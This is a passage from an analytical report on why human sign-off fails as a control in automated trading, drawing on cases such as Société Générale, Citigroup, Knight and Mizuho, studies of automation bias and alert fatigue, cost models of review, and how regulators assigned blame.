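In November 2007, the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to Société Générale twice about Kerviel's trading. Among other things, it asked about 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, that had been bought in two hours. The bank replied with Kerviel's explanations, which nobody had verified.

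Some staff read the alerts, asked about them and took their doubts to managers, but could not make the managers act. In April and May 2007, the middle office told two of Kerviel's senior managers about anomalies that he had not explained coherently, and neither reacted.

The inspectors worked for the bank, which had an interest in showing that its staff had followed the rules. Maxime Legrand, a former auditor, was harsher in Accountancy Age's *Rules widely flouted at SocGen*. He called inspections a sham, carried out by junior staff who lacked the clout to check on traders. But he left in 2004, before the fraud began, so he could only describe the bank's earlier habits.

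### How a phone call exposed the fraud

The alert that ended the fraud came from staff who calculated how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks. In January 2008, eight of Kerviel's fictitious trades with another bank raised that requirement by billions of euros. He cancelled the trades, which had usually been enough to end questions, but the accountants still wanted to understand them.

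One accountant phoned Kerviel several times and could not follow his explanations. Another, one of the few people asking a useful question, asked colleagues to investigate the size of the trades. He later called his own email "an excess of zealousness" because the middle office had already verified the trades, but that verification relied on a forged document.

At a meeting on January 17, Kerviel changed his story and named a different bank as the counterparty. Staff asked for a signed contract or another formal document, and the next day he sent a forged email. A colleague on the trading side knew someone at the second bank and suggested calling him on Saturday. The call revealed that the trade did not exist.

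Many of the fictitious trades named Clickoptions, a company in Société Générale's own group, as the counterparty, so the people making earlier inquiries could also have asked there whether the trades were real.

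## Why do people stop reviewing?

Regulators established what staff at Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Canaccord did, but they seldom asked why. Most of the evidence on why people stop reviewing comes from laboratories and hospitals, where researchers can count the errors a reviewer misses. These studies find that people rely on machines that are usually right, overlook rare faults, and dismiss frequent alerts. Reviewers may also stop simply because careful reading takes more effort than it is worth to them.

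### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it (an omission error) or to follow a wrong instruction from the machine (a commission error).

In *Automation*, Skitka, a psychologist who did research for NASA, had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

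The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the correct information was on the same screen. Even so, students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it.

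Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Too much faith in the aid does not explain these errors well, because the students thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Neither having a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction reduced either kind of error. Students warned beforehand that people rely too much on such aids followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, and Morgan Stanley's second supervisor presumably had other work too.

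Competing work seems to be an important reason people stop reviewing. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Trading staff usually approve orders while doing other work.

Experts also defer to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 (30%) were wrong, which is often enough to notice. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

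### Experiments with AI output

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports, accepting each one or flagging it as incorrect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. On trading desks, rejecting an order probably also takes more effort than approving it, since releasing an order takes one click and rejecting it may mean an argument with the customer.

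Other recent studies suggest that people miss many errors even when checking is their only task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues had inserted into AI-drafted messages to patients. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the altered ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off, the largest errors.

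*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports far less automation bias than Skitka or Dratsch found. Its experiment compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and the rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice from an AI than to accept wrong advice.

The sequence of events may explain much of the difference. Participants in this experiment gave their own answer before receiving advice that contradicted it, so accepting the advice meant changing their minds. A person approving a trade usually sees the machine's proposal first and may never form a view of their own. The experiment also measured only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, so it could not detect when people overlooked a problem that the AI had missed.

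In 2023, the writer Cory Doctorow predicted that checking a machine that is usually right "inevitably becomes 'just press the green button'" (quoted in Willison, 2023). By contrast, participants in the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) were supposed to oversee an AI that graded students' tests, but most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results. They were new to the task, though, and no customers were waiting. Some also said they wanted to get through the tests quickly, so they might not have kept up this level of care for months.

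### When faults are rare

People searching for something are more likely to miss it if it seldom appears. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave expert mammographers the same cancers in two settings. The experts missed 30% of them during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set of cases where it was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Results can be much worse when targets are even rarer. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items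 that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one order in 10,000 were faulty, faults would appear 0.01% of the time, well below that 0.15% threshold.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people want much more evidence before they report one. The standardised effect was very large (1.80), although signs of publication bias suggest the true effect is smaller. Rarity had no significant effect on people's ability to tell a target from anything else.

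The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because they kept learning that there was nothing to find. Someone who approves orders rarely gets such prompt feedback, so these experiments may overstate the effect on a trading desk.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. They do not conclude that it explains the whole effect, because that would be hard to reconcile with twenty years of other research.

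If Caruso and colleagues are right, a reviewer may look at a faulty order and decide it isn't odd enough to query, whereas if mind wandering is the main cause, the reviewer has hardly looked at it. An approval log would be the same in both cases.

Reading an order also differs from searching a picture, because the important figures are usually in the same place every time. Citigroup's list of 711 warnings was more like a search, and people who expect to find nothing may stop searching early. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways people miss rare targets: they stop searching too soon, require too much evidence, or don't direct attention to the features that would reveal the target.

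### Alerts that keep coming

Hospitals have the best data on people who override software. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an interaction with another drug or a patient allergy. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts, depending on the hospital, with a median of 87% for drug interactions, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

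The usual explanation is habituation, meaning that people respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested this against the alternative that clinicians have too many uninformative alerts to sort through. Over three and a half years, the 112 clinicians they studied in and around New York received 326,203 drug alerts and accepted fewer than 1% of them. They also received almost 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations, and accepted about a fifth.

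Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was a further 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was five percentage points higher. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

But when the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders, they did not find the decline in acceptance over time that habituation would predict. Six is a small sample, and an earlier study they cite found that acceptance of alerts about recruiting patients to clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Still, their results suggest that having too many uninformative alerts matters more than how long an alert has been in use.

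*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians also override the ones that could prevent harm. The little that traders have said about their warnings fits this. The trader in Citigroup's 2020 episode had often seen the same window appear because of market data problems unrelated to the order being placed.

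### What careful reading is worth to the reviewer

Even a reviewer with perfect concentration might decide not to read. Careful reading pays the reviewer only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an item is faulty, *d* the chance that reading reveals the fault, *L* the loss that falls on the reviewer if a fault gets through, and *c* the cost of reading.

Suppose a reviewer has 400 items to approve each day and one in 10,000 is faulty. A fault then appears about every 25 working days. Spending nine seconds on each item, as Morgan Stanley's staff did on one of the Apple alerts, takes an hour a day. Spending two minutes on each would take more than 13 hours, so the reviewer would have to skim or skip most of them.

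Reading might not pay even with unlimited time. If it reveals half of all faults, the loss to the reviewer would have to exceed

2 minutes ÷ (0.0001 × 0.5) = 40,000 minutes

or about 83 eight-hour days. Reading is worthwhile for a reviewer who expects to be fired over a missed fault, but probably not for one who expects a reprimand.

The firm may want something different. If a missed fault costs it $1 million and staff time costs $100 an hour, two minutes of reading costs $3.33 and prevents an average loss of $50. The firm should then want someone to read every order, and should hire a second reviewer to make that possible. If a missed fault costs only $10,000, reading prevents an average loss of 50 cents and is not worth paying for. Reading breaks even when a missed fault costs about $67,000.

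When software improves, the reviewer has even less reason to read. If faults become ten times rarer, *L* must be ten times larger to make up for it.

Rare faults are also harder to spot, but this reduces the reviewer's incentive less than the rarity itself does. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, *d* fell from 93% to 70% when *p* fell from 50% to 1%. The fall in *d* alone would raise the necessary *L* by about a third, while the fall in *p* alone would multiply it by 50.

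There is some evidence that incentives affect how people search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the number of rare targets people missed, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applied a similar calculation to an AI model that checks financial briefs written by AI. If checking every line takes 27 minutes and each missed error wastes ten hours, full checking saves time overall only when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. The AI reviewer did check more when the researchers gave it a higher error rate, but not in the pattern the theory predicted. This result doesn't show how closely people follow such a calculation.

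### Customers waiting and colleagues expecting a yes

Time is only part of what a careful review costs. A reviewer who reads carefully will sometimes hold up a sound order, and will then have to deal with an annoyed customer or trader. If *f* is the share of sound orders that the reviewer holds by mistake, and *K* is what each such mistake costs the reviewer, reading pays only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

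Almost all orders are sound, so a small *f* can matter a lot. In the example above, holding 2% of sound orders and losing half an hour over each would add an average of about 0.6 minutes to each approval. The loss from a missed fault would then have to exceed about 108 working days instead of 83.

Trading staff often worked under this sort of pressure. Morgan Stanley's account representative was messaging Miller while Miller's orders approached the limit, and the trader at Daiwa was rushing because the market was about to open. A supervisor may also find it awkward to refuse a request from a colleague at the next desk, because refusing implies that the colleague has misjudged the customer.

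A reviewer may expect to lose less from a bad approval when others have approved the same thing. Knight's chief executive signed his certificate after eight senior employees had signed theirs, and at Goldman an employee kept lifting the circuit breakers partly because nobody objected. If the approval turns out to be a mistake, the reviewer is unlikely to be the only person at fault, whereas a reviewer who blocks a profitable trade has to defend that decision alone.

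Sharing a task can also make people less attentive to it. In an experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

### Were the reviewers being sensible?

As an alternative to the psychological explanations, these calculations suggest that reviewers behaved rationally and the task was badly designed. One hospital's software produced 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. Doctors there would have been foolish to study every alert. In Skitka's experiment, too, relying on the aid was a reasonable strategy for most events, and the students who had it scored higher.

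Among the trading cases, this explanation best fits Goldman's Demand Team and Centeno at Canaccord. The Demand Team had about 17 seconds per request at its busiest, and Goldman could generally deliver the shares it had promised. Reviewing his reports would have taken Centeno most or all of his day.

A rational reviewer should still read more carefully when a fault is more likely or more expensive. Goldman's team used the F3 key even for securities known to be hard to deliver. Morgan Stanley's staff released the order with a wrong price as quickly as the others, and Rochdale's alerts came only about every 15 minutes. In these cases the staff failed to pick out the items that most deserved attention. The hospital data are harder to interpret. Clinicians were less likely to accept repeated reminders, which is sensible, but they rejected almost every drug alert, so they can hardly have been distinguishing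 good alerts from bad ones.

Citigroup's final confirmation is the hardest case for the rational explanation. The trader only had to read one total, which takes perhaps three seconds. Even if only one basket in 10,000 is wrong, reading the total is worthwhile if missing an error would be worse for the trader than losing about eight hours of work, and missing an error of this size surely would be. The explanation's best defence is that the trader had just checked the size in another field and thought a mistake was almost impossible. The click would then be a sensible response to a false belief, which came from trusting the software.

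The calculation also changes when a warning has singled out an order. If one warning in 40 concerns a real mistake, as in the earlier illustration based on Japanese brokers, spending two minutes reading each warning is worthwhile if the reviewer would lose more than two hours and 40 minutes by missing a mistake. Dismissing such warnings unread is rational only if they are much less reliable than that or the reviewer has very little to lose.

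The rational and psychological explanations can both apply to the same person. Someone may sensibly start skipping alerts that are nearly always harmless and then, out of habit, skip one that matters.

### What the trading record can confirm

The trading cases provide much better evidence of how much work people had than of what was going on in their minds.

| Explanation | Evidence from trading | How strong it is |
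|---|---|---|
| Too much to read | Counts of requests and reports, with logged times, at Goldman's Demand Team and Canaccord | Confirmed |
| Automation bias | The Citigroup trader accepted a wrong total from the software | Suggested by one clear episode |
| Rare faults | Japanese brokers counted about 26 erroneous orders per million trades | Faults were rare, but nobody measured whether this made people miss more |
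| Habituation to alerts | Remarks about frequent warnings at Citigroup, Mizuho and Daiwa | Suggested |
| Weak incentives | Nobody objected when a Goldman employee lifted the circuit breakers | Suggested, since what reviewers expected to lose is unknown |

Morgan Stanley's case confirms another reason, which none of these experiments tested: a supervisor had misunderstood what the credit threshold was for.

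Firms could test for habituation with data their systems may already collect. They would need to compare how long each trader took over the first, tenth and hundredth appearance of a warning, and how often the trader changed the order afterwards.

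## Who bore the blame and the cost?

A person who signs off on a trade can be blamed if it goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if the operator had little control over the system. The operator then protects the system in the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver, by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

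If sign-off works this way in trading, the people who gave approval should have borne the consequences of the failures. They could have faced legal penalties from a regulator or court, discipline by their employer, or damage to their reputation. Legal liability is the easiest to check because penalties are public, and most of it fell on firms.

### Regulators mostly fined firms

Morgan Stanley paid $4 million and was censured over the Apple orders. The SEC charged nobody on the desk and named none of the staff who had released the orders or raised the limit. Goldman paid $7 million over its options orders without admitting wrongdoing. In 2016 it paid another $15 million over the F3 key. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

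Citigroup paid fines to three regulators for the events of May 2022. Besides the two British fines, a German subsidiary paid €12,975,000, according to *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), an announcement from BaFin, the German financial regulator. The subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to the London firm but remained responsible for that monitoring, as Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) explains.

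| Case | Penalty on the firm | Trading loss | The person who signed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, Apple orders | $4 million (SEC) | $5.3 million, borne by its customer Rochdale | Unnamed, any discipline undisclosed |
| Goldman, circuit breakers | $7 million (SEC) | About $38 million | Unnamed |
| Goldman, F3 key | $15 million (SEC) | None known | Unnamed |
| Knight | $12 million (SEC) | More than $460 million | Chief executive's certificate found defective, but only the firm charged |
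| Citigroup | £27.8 million (FCA), £33.9 million (Prudential Regulation Authority), €13 million (BaFin) | $48 million | Unnamed, reportedly put on leave |
| Mizuho | ¥10 million (Tokyo Stock Exchange) | Almost ¥40 billion, partly recovered in court | Unnamed |
| Canaccord, unread reports | $80 million (US regulators, for wider failures) | Unknown | FINRA brought a case against Centeno by name |
| False certificate at a closing firm | Unknown | None known | FINRA disciplined the signer |

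Knight's trading loss was about 38 times its penalty, so the fine cannot have added much to its reasons for caution. Morgan Stanley's customer, by contrast, bore the loss on the Apple shares, and the firm is not known to have lost anything on them.

The FCA's calculation of its fine shows what it was punishing. It started with the £480.8 million that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, the month in which Citigroup's New York desk got a hard block on the total value of a basket. It took 15% of this because it considered the breach serious, reduced the result by 45%, mainly for Citigroup's repairs and cooperation, and then applied the 30% discount for settling:

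£480.8 million × 0.15 × 0.55 × 0.70 ≈ £27.8 million

Citigroup's fine was calculated from the revenue it earned during the nine years it had no hard block in London, and the trader's decision to override 646 soft warnings did not affect it. Citigroup added the block 11 days after the incident, which makes the nine-year delay hard to excuse.

The Prudential Regulation Authority called the trader's input mistake the "immediate cause" of the error, but it fined the bank for weak controls over four years. It considered those weaknesses more serious because it had repeatedly warned the bank about them. It also credited the trader with discovering the error.

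Readers cannot learn from these notices whom to blame, but the missing names do not necessarily mean that regulators were lenient. Settlements with firms often leave employees anonymous, and British law gives certain rights to respond to anyone a notice identifies and criticises, so a regulator has a practical reason to write "the trader".

### When the signature was false

Regulators did pursue some individuals. FINRA brought its case over the 383 unread reports against Centeno himself, and it disciplined the man who had signed and backdated a certificate at a firm that was closing. Both had put something false on record. By clicking "Reviewed", Centeno claimed to have read a report, whereas the Citigroup trader who clicked "Override soft warnings" did not claim to have read the warnings.

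People who signed off seem to have faced legal liability mainly when they signed a false statement, and much less when they had only failed to check. The SEC, for example, did not charge Knight's chief executive over the honest mistake in his certificate.

A case against Wedbush, a Los Angeles broker, is an exception. The firm admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million over market access violations, and two of its top officials also settled, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Morgan Stanley pays $4M to SEC over market access violations* (2014). Personal liability reached senior people, whereas in a moral crumple zone it would have fallen on the person operating the system.

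The harshest punishments went to people who had deceived the reviewers. Miller received 30 months in prison for the Apple fraud, followed by three years of supervised release. In 2010, a Paris court sentenced Kerviel to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay Société Générale's entire €4.9 billion loss. An appeal court reduced the damages to €1 million in 2016 because the bank's poor controls had contributed to the loss. France's banking regulator had already fined the bank €4 million.

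### Discipline inside the firm

Much less is known about what employers did. Unnamed sources in American Banker's *Citigroup’s fat-finger trade seen costing bank more than $50 million* said that the Citigroup trader had been working from home on the bank holiday and that the bank put the trader on leave while it reviewed the incident. Caproasia's *Citigroup Fat-Finger Trader Received 711 Warnings But Approved the Orders* (2024) adds that the trader has since left Citigroup, but gives no source. Even if this is right, the trader may have resigned, been dismissed or moved to another job two years later for unrelated reasons.

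Goldman may have disciplined people other than those who lifted the circuit breakers. The Financial Times reported in August 2013 that the bank had put four senior technology specialists on leave, but it is unclear whether the Mission Control employee was among them. The SEC did not say whether Morgan Stanley disciplined anyone for releasing the Apple orders, and what happened to the Mizuho employee is also unknown.

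Discipline tends to become public only when an employee fights it. Fortune (2023) describes the case of Ian Weir, a Citigroup equities trader in London who lost his job after Hong Kong's securities regulator fined the bank about $45 million because staff had made false claims about trades to attract clients' interest. Weir said the bank had used him as a scapegoat, and a British employment tribunal ruled that it had dismissed him unfairly. The case did not involve automated trading or a nominal review, so it is not evidence of how often firms dismiss people for careless approvals. But it shows that a bank can be fined and also discipline an employee, so when a regulator fines only the firm, its staff may still have been punished.

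Discipline may matter more to the trader than the fine. Citigroup could absorb a $48 million loss, but a trader who loses a job after a famous mistake may struggle to find another. The theory of the moral crumple zone is hardest to test here, because disciplinary decisions are in personnel files.

### The story of the careless trader

The public account of the Citigroup incident quickly settled on one trader, who the bank said in 2022 had made an error when entering a transaction. Two years later, after accepting the regulators' findings about its controls, Citigroup still said the matter "arose from an individual error" (Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024)). The statement also said the bank had strengthened its systems. Both points were true, but Citigroup put the trader's mistake first, while the FCA's announcement began with failures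 in the firm's systems and controls.

News reports made the trader look more careless than the evidence supports. The trader typed a dollar amount into a field meant for index units, but early reports blamed an extra zero, which is a simpler mistake. The trader's computer showed a single pop-up containing 711 lines, which took one click to dismiss. Fortune (2024) described 711 separate pop-ups and called the incident one of the costliest typos ever.

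Fortune also covered the bank's inadequate controls, but a trader who ignores 711 warnings makes a better headline than a missing hard block in London. Of these cases, this one comes closest to Elish's theory, except that the trader who took the reputational blame remained anonymous. Only colleagues and prospective employers were likely to know who it was.

Public blame in Tokyo went largely to senior people at the stock exchange, whose software had prevented Mizuho from cancelling its order. The Mizuho employee remained anonymous. The exchange's chief executive, Takuo Tsurushima, resigned along with the executive in charge of its computer system and a managing director, according to Investment Executive's *Tokyo exchange officers resign*. Other top executives took a 10% pay cut for three months, and the exchange censured two directors by name.

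### Mizuho v. Tokyo Stock Exchange

In Mizuho's lawsuit, the courts made the fullest attempt to divide a loss between those who let an erroneous order through and those who failed to stop it. Mizuho lost almost ¥40 billion on the J-Com shares and sued the exchange for ¥41.5 billion in October 2006. In December 2009, the Tokyo District Court awarded it about ¥10.7 billion and said the exchange was more to blame (The Japan Times, 2009). Both sides appealed, and the High Court upheld the award in July 2013 (The Japan Times, *TSE ¥11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld*, 2013). The money was compensation, despite the word "fine" in the headline.

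The exchange's contract with its members made it liable only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. Sumida's *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*, a translation of the judgment with a commentary, reports that the High Court agreed that the exchange had a duty to provide a system that could process cancellations. But the faulty software had run for more than five years without trouble, and the two sides disagreed about whether anyone could have found the bug. The court therefore did not consider the bug gross negligence, so the exchange owed nothing for it.

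The exchange had to pay because its staff did not halt trading in time. At around 9:30, two minutes after the order, someone at the exchange raised the possibility of a halt. Others doubted it was necessary, because it would stop other members from trading. By 9:33:25, buyers had bought 43,535 J-Com shares, three times as many as existed, so the sellers could not deliver them all. The court held that the responsible department should have recognised the emergency by about 9:33:30 and could have halted trading by 9:35:00. At 9:37:25, the head of the department phoned Mizuho to announce a halt, eight seconds after Mizuho had finished buying back its own order.

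The court thus treated the power to halt trading as a duty to halt it when circumstances required. The exchange had to pay ¥10.7 billion for its managers' hesitation, but nothing for the software fault that had blocked the cancellation. The legal scholar Morita, whom Sumida cites, criticised the 9:35:00 cutoff as too abstract and arbitrary. The criticism is understandable because the court gave the managers only about 90 seconds to get approval for a halt and carry it out, and moving the cutoff by even a minute would have changed the damages.

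The court then reduced the damages by 30% for Mizuho's own fault. It counted the employee's mistake, the missing limit on order size and the missing second check all as the firm's fault, and assigned no share to the employee, who was not a party to the case.

Mizuho bore far more than 30% of the loss. If the award was 70% of the loss caused by the delay, ignoring legal fees, that loss was about ¥15 billion:

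¥10.7 billion ÷ 0.70 ≈ ¥15.3 billion

Mizuho's 30% share applied only to the ¥15 billion of damage that a timely halt would have prevented. It had to bear the other ¥25 billion or so in full. Mizuho therefore bore nearly three-quarters of its total loss, although the district court had found the exchange more to blame.

The exchange paid ¥13.2 billion, including interest, two weeks after the first judgment (Mondo Visione, *Notice regarding judgment in litigation against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc*, 2013). The High Court later lowered the interest rate from 6% to 5%. The case ended in September 2015, almost ten years after the order, when the Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals and Mizuho recorded a gain of about ¥12.8 billion (Mizuho Securities, *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc*, 2015).

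Within two weeks of the order, Japan's financial regulator instructed both the exchange and Mizuho to improve their operations. The exchange fined Mizuho ¥10 million the following March.

### What a person in the loop is for

A person in an automated system can serve purposes other than absorbing blame. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles, and several of them appear in the trading cases. A person in a corrective role is there to catch errors, as Morgan Stanley's account representative was when she asked Miller about the size of his orders. A person in a friction role slows the system down, which is what CBOE wanted from manual entry. A person in an accountability role is there to be held legally liable, and a person in a stand-in role is there to show that a human was involved.

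The paper argues that rules often require a human without specifying which role the human should fill. A trader can fill an accountability role by typing a user name, but a corrective role requires time, information and the power to stop an order. A sign-off designed for accountability will therefore probably be a poor way to catch errors.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo et al., 2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish three arrangements, in which a person only monitors a system, takes a single action at the end, or exchanges information with the system repeatedly while it works. Chiodo and colleagues argue that choosing among them involves an unavoidable trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining technically how the system reached its result. They also warn that the law may make scapegoats of people whose involvement could not have prevented the failure.

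Most trading sign-offs are single actions at the end of the process, such as clicking "OK". The click makes it easy to identify who let an order through, but it doesn't explain why the order was wrong. To explain the Citigroup order, investigators had to trace a missing index price through a display field and a warning. At Société Générale, staff exchanged emails with Kerviel for months, and it became harder to say who had approved what because several departments had some responsibility for accepting his explanations.

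In the trading cases, regulators avoided some of this difficulty by holding the firm responsible for both its traders and its software. They did not have to decide how much of Citigroup's error came from each.

### Why name a signatory at all?

The best reason to name an individual, even when the firm pays the fines, is that it gives someone a personal interest in refusing. When a whole desk approves an order, everyone gains from the trade and nobody in particular suffers if it goes wrong. A named signatory who could lose a licence has a reason to ask awkward questions, and can point to that risk when a colleague wants quick approval.

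The example in the previous section gives an idea of how large that interest must be. There, careful reading was worthwhile only if missing a fault cost the reviewer more than about 83 working days. A six-month suspension without pay costs about 125. But the reviewer would also consider the chance *q* that a missed fault actually leads to a suspension, so reading pays only if

125*q* > 83

or *q* is above about 66%. With the cost of holding up sound orders included, the threshold was 108 days, so *q* must exceed 86%.

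Regulators suspended none of the people who released the Apple orders or clicked through Citigroup's warnings, so *q* appears to be close to zero for a careless approval. The threat of dismissal may be more effective, because dismissal is worse for the employee and the employer need not prove that a rule was broken. But requiring a signature does not create the incentive that justifies the requirement unless someone is likely to be penalized.

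Larger penalties also have drawbacks. A signatory who faces ruin for a bad approval but no penalty for a needless refusal will reject many good orders. Penalties also can't help a reviewer detect an error that isn't visible on the screen. At Citigroup, the Value at Benchmark field showed the number the trader expected, and it would have shown the same number however severe the penalty. Punishing people for errors they could not have found would create the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

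### Rules that attach a name to an algorithm

Some rules require a named person to be responsible for the software, either in addition to individual orders or instead of them. Under the British rules that the FCA summarised in its Citigroup notice, a firm may deploy or substantially update an algorithm only if someone designated by senior management authorises it and trading limits are already in place.

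Britain's certification regime goes further by requiring the firm to certify, at least once a year, that such people are fit and proper to do their jobs. It covers staff who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm or a material change to one, and those who monitor whether an algorithm still complies with the firm's obligations. These staff must also follow the FCA's conduct rules, which require due skill, care and diligence, so the FCA can penalise carelessness without proving that anyone made a false statement. In July 2025, the Treasury proposed removing the certification regime from legislation so that the regulators could replace it with a more flexible one.

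The American approach focuses on the people who build the software. Since January 2017, FINRA has required anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares to register as a securities trader. The requirement, now in FINRA Rule 1220, also covers those who supervise this work day to day. Candidates must pass a qualification exam, and registration brings them under FINRA's disciplinary rules. A junior programmer who writes part of the code under a lead developer's direction does not have to register.

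These rules require sign-off when there is usually more time to think. Knight introduced its new router code over several days, and a named approver could have asked whether all eight servers had received it. At Goldman, an approver could have asked who had reviewed the configuration of the new options system. Either question would have helped only if the approver checked the answer. The rules would have done little at Morgan Stanley, where the software correctly stopped the orders and the staff who released them had not designed or deployed an algorithm.

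## When does human sign-off work as a control?

Citigroup changed its London trading controls within two weeks of the May 2022 incident. According to the FCA, the bank cut its hard block on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million on May 5. A day later, it lowered the price move that suspends an order from 15% to 5%, the level it had used before the pandemic. On May 13, it added a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion, the limit its New York desk was already using. The same day, it extended its hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume to orders sent through CitiSmart's algorithms.

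These changes do not depend on traders reading more carefully. The Prudential Regulation Authority ordered an outside review of Citigroup that July. The reviewer considered that the bank had acted to prevent a similar incident, but found that it tested its systems one at a time and did not follow orders through the whole chain.

### Limits that nobody can click through

Both British regulators called a hard block on the basket's total value the "primary preventive control" for this kind of error. A soft block works only if the trader reads the warning, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders could easily click through Citigroup's warnings. The FCA added that a hard block makes deliberate abuse of the system harder. A warning does not stop someone who placed the order on purpose, as Miller did with the Apple shares.

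However, a limit high enough to allow ordinary business catches only very large errors. Citigroup's new $4 billion limit is 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed two extra zeros, the basket would have been worth $5.8 billion and the limit would have stopped it. With one extra zero, it would have been worth $580 million, an average of about $1.7 million for each of its 349 stocks. That basket would probably have passed every hard block and triggered only the soft warning for baskets above $100 million, so a person reading the warning is still the main control for an error of that size.

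A much lower limit would catch more errors but would also stop legitimate orders, which can be expensive. In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of one company at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order. Citigroup's Electronic Execution desk noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, in time for the closing auction. The second part missed the auction, and the desk did not notice the rejected sale until afterwards. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares and sold none, which pushed up the closing price. When the price fell back the next morning, the bank lost $2.7 million.

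The limit was only one cause of this loss. The desk's screen did not show that the two orders belonged together, and the trader had not told the desk about them. Citigroup later changed CitiSmart to keep orders within each exchange's limits, which removed the need for a hurried repair.

Suppose a share *e* of the orders that a limit stops are mistakes, each mistake would have cost *L*, and stopping a legitimate order costs *K*. The limit is worth having if

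*e* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *K*

If *L* is the $48 million loss of May 2022 and *K* is the $2.7 million loss of 2018, the limit saves money when more than about 5% of the orders it stops are mistakes. Both losses happened on unusually bad days. If a risk officer can clear a legitimate order in ten minutes, *K* is usually far smaller, and the limit saves money even if nearly all the orders it stops are legitimate.

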